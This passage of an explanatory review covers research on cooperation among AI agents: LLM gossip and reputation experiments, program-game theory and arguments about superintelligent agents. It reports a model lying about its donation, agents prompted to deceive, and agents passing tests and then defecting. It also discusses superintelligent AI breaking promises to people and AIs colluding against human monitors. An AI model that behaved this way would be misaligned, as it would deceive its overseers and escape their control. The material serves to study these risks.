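| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 94 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 24 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek behaved almost as the theory predicts, cooperating when a reputation was worth having and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o mini gave nearly every time there was gossip, even when giving could not benefit it, so its 99 per cent giving rate is weak evidence that it was responding to the incentive. These results support the view that more capable models respond more to incentives, rather than cooperating less across the board.

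Gossip also changed behaviour in a simulated market with six buyers and six sellers, where high-quality goods cost more to make and buyers could publish reviews. When the reasoning version of DeepSeek played all the parts, sellers chose high quality 11 per cent of the time without reviews and 99 per cent with them. Reviews made almost no difference with o4-mini, which chose high quality 82 per cent of the time without them and 83 per cent with them.

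Cooperation was less reliable when both players chose at the same time. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same costs and benefits, DeepSeek with reasoning still cooperated every time and o4-mini cooperated in 95 per cent of cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in only 23 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 17 per cent.

### Lies, and what a signal means

False reports can destroy cooperation in the models of gossip, so Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the language models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the messages with their own experience.

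Letting donors publish their own accounts did more damage to cooperation, even though recipients still reported what had happened. Cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 for Kimi K2 and from 69 to zero for Qwen3-235B. One Qwen donor kept its point and claimed to have given it, reasoning that others would not know which of two conflicting reports to believe. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini gave at least 94 per cent of the time and almost always told the truth. The results for three of the eight models contradict Zhu and colleagues' interpretation of the experiment as evidence of robustness.

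In another experiment, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0. o4-mini gave 99 per cent of the time when the prompts explained that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning, but only 20 per cent without the explanation. One o4-mini donor refused on the grounds that nobody had agreed what the signals meant, so a good signal might bring no reward.

The models had learned what praise and criticism mean from human writing, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the cooperation may depend on this. Although the agents were instructed to be selfish, they didn't have to invent a system of reputation, because they had already learned why a bad reputation matters.

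### Why the two studies disagree

The incentive to protect a reputation was much stronger in the gossip experiments than in CoopEval. If the only punishment for defecting is that the next partner refuses to cooperate, a defector in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma saves 1 point and risks losing 2 in a round that has a 0.8 chance of happening. Cooperating is better only if the chance that the partner would punish the defection is more than 1/(0.8 × 2), or about 62 per cent. In the gossip experiments' donation game, a defector risks losing 5 points with a weight of 0.99, so the chance only has to be more than about 20 per cent. Longer punishments would lower both thresholds.

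CoopEval also put different models together, including some that often defected at the start. In the gossip experiments all nine agents ran the same model, so an agent inclined to reward good conduct would generally meet others like it. The gossip prompts also described the agents as far-sighted and explained how to check whether a strategy was an equilibrium. Agents saw the whole log of messages instead of three rounds of moves, and each message included a judgement of the donor as well as a report.

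Some of these differences probably matter less than others. When Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.5, o4-mini still gave 97 per cent of the time and DeepSeek with reasoning 80 per cent, so a γ of 0.99 was not essential. Removing the advice about equilibria made no difference to DeepSeek and hardly any to o4-mini. Both models also cooperated almost fully with the agreed binary signals, so they didn't need detailed messages. The larger benefit and the uniform populations remain plausible explanations, but neither study varied either of them on its own.

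### Learning what a reputation is worth

An agent that wasn't trained on human writing has to discover that its reputation matters. *The Reciprocity Gradient* explains why this is hard to learn by trial and error. A gift changes the donor's rating, the rating changes how later partners treat the donor, and their choices change their own ratings. By the time a reward arrives, the agent can't easily tell which of its earlier actions caused it.

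Lin and colleagues calculate these effects instead of waiting for them. In their game a donor gives any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then publishes a rating from 0 to 1. For a small change in the agent's behaviour,

change in payoff = b × (change in what others give it) − c × (change in what it gives).

To find the change in what others give, the agent multiplies two quantities: how much its behaviour raises its rating, and how much more a partner gives for each extra point of rating. It estimates the second from a model of each partner.

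Suppose that for each unit given, the giver loses c = 1 and the recipient gains b = 3. Suppose also that giving 0.1 more raises the agent's rating by 0.1, and that the next partner gives 0.5 more for each extra point of rating. The agent then loses 0.1 by giving more but gains 3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 from the next partner, so it learns to give more. In an established population, the agent trained this way reached 99 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff, as did an agent with direct access to its partners' strategies. The agent trained this way also learned which ratings to give others.

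By the same formula, such an agent could not start cooperation among unconditional defectors. They give it nothing whatever its rating, so the first term is zero and only the cost of giving remains. The agent would correctly learn to give nothing. With better learning, an agent can estimate the value of a reputation in its community, but a good reputation has value only if others already reward it.

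### Agents that read each other's programs

Records and gossip describe a partner's past, but an agent that can read its partner's program can work out what the partner will do next, even if the two have never met. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can write and understand such programs.

The researchers first took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from an open-source library. For each one, a model had to predict from the code whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84 per cent after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every meaningful name with a meaningless one, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Across the models,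 strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents wrote Python programs to play ten rounds on their behalf, and each program received the other's code as an input. The agents could then inspect the code and results before writing new programs, which they did ten times in each run. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. The Coin Game has no famous strategies that a model could copy from its training data.

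Readable code could, in principle, overcome the problem of a known last round. A program that will defect in round ten contains the instruction to do so, and the other program can check for this before it starts cooperating. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning agents with transparent strategies did not settle on cooperation.

The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it would help. The honest agents wrote many defences against exploitation and did most of the direct imitation of opponents. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones to use feints. The agents told only to maximise their payoff mixed exploitation with defence.

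The deceptive agents did not score substantially more than their opponents in either game. However, the same model, Kimi K2, wrote all the programs, so a deceptive agent's opponent could always read code as well as the agent could write it. The experiment doesn't show how an agent would fare against a much better programmer.

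## Arguments about agents more capable than any yet tested

Nobody has run an experiment on agents that far surpass people at planning, negotiating and deceiving. Claims about whether such agents would cooperate are extrapolated from theorems about idealised programs, the behaviour of weaker systems and human history. Whether advanced AI agents would cooperate with each other is also a separate question from whether they would cooperate with people, and the two can have opposite answers.

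### Reasons to expect more cooperation

Advanced agents would presumably be better at recognizing the benefits of cooperation. An agent that reliably worked out what it would later lose by defecting would avoid the mistake that the lower-scoring students at Warwick often made.

Better memory should help too. Under the matching-moves rule that Hilbe and colleagues found, players who remembered 100 rounds could sustain cooperation in a game without end even if the benefit were only 1 per cent above the cost. In a shorter relationship, extra memory soon stops helping. If the chance of another round, w, is 0.9, the benefit must exceed the cost by at least 11 per cent however much the players remember, because w has to be greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b.

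A software agent, unlike a person, may also be paired with a copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, set out the argument that the agent should then cooperate, because its copy will probably make the same choice. If q is the probability that the two choices match, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, while causal decision theorists reject it because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

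Some writers on AI forums argue that agents with different goals could ally without losing much, by building a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals and handing their resources over to it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a similar plan in which two superintelligent AIs supervise the construction of a third and transfer power to it in small steps. Suppose that fighting over some resources would destroy a fifth of them. Two equally strong agents can then each expect 40 per cent of the original amount from a fight, and 50 per cent from a successor that values their goals equally. But each agent must be able to check that the other hasn't tampered with the successor.

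Agents that are good at individual tasks don't necessarily cooperate well. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Teammates on a shared task have little reason to exploit each other, so the problem seems to be poor coordination rather than bad motives. Newer models may coordinate better.

It also matters why an agent cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, whose work on program games appears below, mention reports that some OpenAI agents ended their own runs in 2026 to get information for others. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue that such behaviour has several possible explanations, with different predictions. An agent that cares about its group for the group's own sake should keep helping a copy when their rewards conflict, while one that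 helps its copies only because they share its goals should stop.

### Cooperation by reading code

In a program game, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing only its own program.

Game theorists found in the 1980s that players can cooperate in a single meeting, without reputations, if they submit programs that can read each other's code. Their program cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 points each, while a player who submits any other program against this one faces defection and earns at most 1.

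*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Its weakness is that two versions with trivial differences in their code would defect against each other. A population of such programs would therefore split into groups that defect against one another.

A program could instead simulate its partner and copy the result, but two programs that did this would simulate each other for ever. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that avoids this by cooperating outright 1 per cent of the time and running the simulation otherwise. When it meets a copy of itself, each level of simulation has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain has about a hundred levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy that move. An unconditional defector gains little from the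 occasional free cooperation, averaging 1.04 points instead of the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

LaVictoire and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. No defector can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

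Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for the other. The theorem is that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

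1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, the first FairBot finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then so does each part, and "A and B" is therefore true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof, so both programs cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so two FairBots still cooperate even if they use different programming languages and proof systems. The programs need enough computing power to find the proofs, but LaVictoire and colleagues point out that a version with a limit on proof length also works if the limit is high enough.

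FairBot would have a much easier start among defectors than Tit for Tat, because it loses nothing in the first round. A lone FairBot finds no proof, defects and earns 1 like everyone else. Any meeting with another FairBot then puts it ahead. If p is the share of its meetings that are with other FairBots and reading a partner's code costs k points, FairBots do better than the defectors when

3p + (1 − p) − k > 1,

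or p > k/2. If reading is free, any share will do. If it costs a tenth of a point, they need more than 5 per cent, about what a cluster of Tit for Tat players needs at w = 0.9.

Selection did favour such programs in a simulation from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The simulation used eight programs, including DupocBot, a FairBot with a limit on proof length. Every population that started with random proportions of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. But none of these populations started with almost all defectors, and no new programs appeared during a run.

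In most of the runs, DupocBot ended up alongside unconditional cooperators, which did just as well as it did. Mutation could then introduce defectors that exploit them. With Axelrod's payoffs, a defector could invade such a population once unconditional cooperators made up more than half of it. The threshold is the same for strict Tit for Tat in a long game.

PrudentBot, another program by LaVictoire and colleagues, removes this weakness. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots but exploits unconditional cooperators. If the partner also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the partner's search would fail, which requires a stronger proof system than the partner's. Duclaux and colleagues show that, when both programs have limited searches, proving this failure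 can take more work than the search itself.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a version of DupocBot with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Löb's theorem now leads two of these apparently trusting programs to defect against each other. When one meets DupocBot, it cooperates and DupocBot defects. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists such counterintuitive outcomes among the approach's unsolved problems, and adds that being able to simulate a partner can also make new threats possible.

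### A gain too large to refuse

At w = 0.9, two players who always cooperate expect to earn 30 points each. A selfish player will defect if given a chance to end the game with a defection that earns more than 30. A more patient player, with w = 0.99, would still defect, but only for more than 300 points.

Intelligence may make decisive opportunities to defect more common, because a capable agent can look for them or create them. It may also make defection happen earlier. An agent that expects its partner to get such an opportunity soon has a reason to defect first, much as players who know which round is last defect before it.

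One reply is to break the gain into pieces. If a prize is worth 40 points but an agent can seize only a tenth of it at a time, seizing that tenth gains 4 points and ends a relationship worth 30. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a related idea called disarmament, in which players take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks that the other has completed a step before taking the next one. The steps must be arranged so that neither side ever gains by stopping. Such an arrangement doesn't always exist, and finding out whether it does can require an impractical amount of computation. Some advantages are also hard to divide, such as a surprise attack that is useful only if it completely disables the other side.

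Program equilibrium is a different reply, since it works in a single meeting and doesn't rely on future rounds. But it works only if the program an agent shows is the one that will make the decision.

### Partners who cannot retaliate

People often stop cooperating with a weak partner. Axelrod cites Julius Caesar's view that the allies of his rival Pompey deserted because they thought Pompey would lose. When a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, its best customers likewise stop paying and complain of faulty goods. In both cases w has fallen because the relationship probably won't last.

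A high w doesn't sustain cooperation if one side cannot hurt the other. In the grim trigger formula, w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), P is what the stronger side earns after the weaker side stops cooperating. If the weaker side can lower the stronger side's payoff only to 2.5 instead of 1, the required w rises from 1/2 to 0.8. If it can't lower that payoff below 3, no w is high enough.

Foresight can give other agents a reason to protect the weak. Suppose three agents have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can eliminate the third, but the stronger survivor could then eliminate the other. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive. A small change in strengths can remove this protection. If the strengths are 4, 4 and 5, the two weaker agents can safely combine against the strongest, because neither could then defeat the other.

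### Deception and unreadable code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed that language models can write and read short game-playing programs, but nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their programs differ from language models in this way, and suggest that research into how networks work internally could help to close the gap.

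Cooperation may not require complete information about a partner. In a second set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program partial information about its partner. They measured transparency from 0, where a program has no information about which partner it faces, to 1, where it has complete information. A program cooperated if there was a high enough probability that its partner was one it would cooperate with under complete information.

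| Certainty required before cooperating | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1 |

The figures concern information about how programs behave. When programs required 80 per cent certainty, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation.

In these simulations the information was incomplete, but no program could tamper with it. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the partner but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Tests of behaviour don't solve this problem if an agent can tell a test from a real interaction, since it can behave well during the test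 and defect afterwards.

More intelligence would help agents both to deceive and to detect deception. In the reputation models, whether cooperation survives deception depends on the share of defections that go unnoticed. That share could stay the same if both abilities improve together, so the effect of more intelligence depends on which improves faster. Nobody has good evidence on that for advanced agents.

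An agent's willingness to be inspected proves little about its honesty unless the inspector is competent. An honest agent would want to be easy to read because others would then trust it, but a dishonest agent gains even more from seeming easy to read.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not keep a stable reputation, and its promises are not binding. The paper proposes letting agents negotiate contracts. Contracts also produced the most cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of six models, but someone has to enforce them. If the agents are more capable than the enforcer, the problem of unequal power returns.

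### Agreeing on the shares

Agents that trust each other completely can still fail to agree. Suppose two agents can share 10 points, but both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. A split of 6 and 4 is an equilibrium whichever agent gets the 6. If both demand 6, each is playing its part in a different equilibrium, and both get nothing. Patience doesn't solve this problem, because the folk theorem allows very unequal arrangements between patient players.

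*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses this kind of failure with programs that renegotiate. If their first demands conflict, the programs can move to an outcome that is better for both than conflict. For example, two agents that both demanded 6 might take 3 each. However, the fallback must not reward stubbornness, or both agents will start by demanding more.

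Advanced agents might also avoid fights by agreeing on who would win. Imagine that one country would defeat another nine times in ten, and that war would cost each a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting the stronger country take over unless the die came up ten. But if it did come up ten, the stronger country could attack anyway. That would raise the weaker country's overall chance of being conquered from 90 to 99 per cent, so it has no reason to agree to the roll unless someone can enforce the result.

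### Training that leaves others out

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the usual way of building AI prepares it badly for dealing with others. Developers train models on fixed collections of text and against fixed reward models, then score them on fixed tests. Once such a system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it. The more aggressively it exploits a pattern in their behaviour, the sooner they change that behaviour.

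Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a sufficiently intelligent system could predict how others will adapt, because the wide use of a new system creates unprecedented situations and people may react to the predictions themselves. They add that even a correct prediction would not give an AI the legitimacy to decide for everyone. They use "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which is broader than cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma.

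They also reply to the argument that competition will favour cooperative AI without any special effort. Selection produces cooperation when partners recognise each other and meet repeatedly, when reputation and punishment work, and when selection acts before too much damage is done. But AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. Models and experiments on reciprocity support this reply. In them, cooperation usually collapsed when partners couldn't recognise each other or were unlikely to meet many more times.

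The evidence that ordinary training makes agents uncooperative is more mixed. Piche and colleagues found that language models became greedy when each agent was trained on its own payoff. But Tewolde and colleagues tested models with no special training in cooperation, and selection among them still led to almost full cooperation in repeated games. Trivedi and colleagues would answer that such games have fixed rules and familiar partners. That objection is fair, but it implies that the problem lies in the agents' circumstances as much as in their training.

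Giving each agent good goals would not be enough either, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two agents each provide part of a service, which is only as good as its worse part. Both care about the service's quality almost as much as people do, but each gets a small bonus for providing the lower-quality part. If both choose a quality of 7, each earns 9. If one drops to 6, it earns 10. The other would then do better by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is a quality of 0, where each earns 2. More careful reasoning leads the agents to this result unless they can commit themselves.

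### Agreements between AIs and people

AIs that could make reliable agreements with each other might still break their agreements with people. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* considers an AI that is still weak enough for people to shut down. The AI promises to use a large share of its future resources for humanity's benefit if people let it become superintelligent. *If Anyone Builds It* gives two reasons why the AI would break this promise.

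There are two reasons to doubt that a superintelligent AI would keep its promises to people. The first is that it probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake. Keeping promises helps people because they deal with each other repeatedly. Natural selection could not easily produce a mind that kept its word only when that was useful, so people evolved a general dislike of cheating. AI training works differently and is unlikely to find the same shortcut. The second reason is that a superintelligent AI would have nothing to fear from people and nothing more to gain from them, like a player in the last round of a repeated game. European colonists were in a similar position when they broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist, though some colonists mostly kept their agreements.

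A sincere commitment would not help unless people could recognise it. The essay compares them to a buyer offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer who can't tell whether it works needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that it does. But dealers who know the buyer can't tell will bring out the broken cars, so the buyer can't rely on past averages.

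The theory of program equilibrium supports the same conclusion. FairBot gets others to cooperate because it would defect if they didn't. People who released an AI because it seemed fairly trustworthy would also release a deceptive one that seemed the same, so their decision would give the AI no reason to be honest. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, and an agent like it would treat such people the same way. It could cooperate fully with other AIs and exploit people while following a single consistent rule.

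This argument is strongest for an AI that has already become too powerful to stop. Until then, people can retaliate by withholding computing power, money and legal permission. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep their deals, but expects them to stop once they become superintelligent. No experiment has tested that expectation. In the gossip game, GPT-4o mini kept giving when it had nothing to gain, while more capable reasoning models stopped. This result fits the essay's concern, but all of those models had been told to be selfish, so it is weak evidence about whether good habits from training would survive.

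Perrault and Wilder suggest ways to find out why a model cooperates, such as varying whether its partner will learn of its decision. A model that cooperates only when the partner will find out probably does so to get something in return. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour in such tests changes greatly with the framing of the task, so the results may not carry over to later systems.

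Another proposal is to have AIs watch each other and reward them for reporting misconduct. This would put the AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation means keeping quiet. Critics on AI forums reply that the AIs would understand and communicate with each other far better than with people. They compare the AIs to rival colonial powers, which could be bitter enemies and still agree on how to divide a territory without consulting its inhabitants.

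Duclaux and colleagues conclude from their simulations that designers should control how much such agents can learn about each other. However, agents that negotiate contracts or share resources on people's behalf need much the same information to trust each other.
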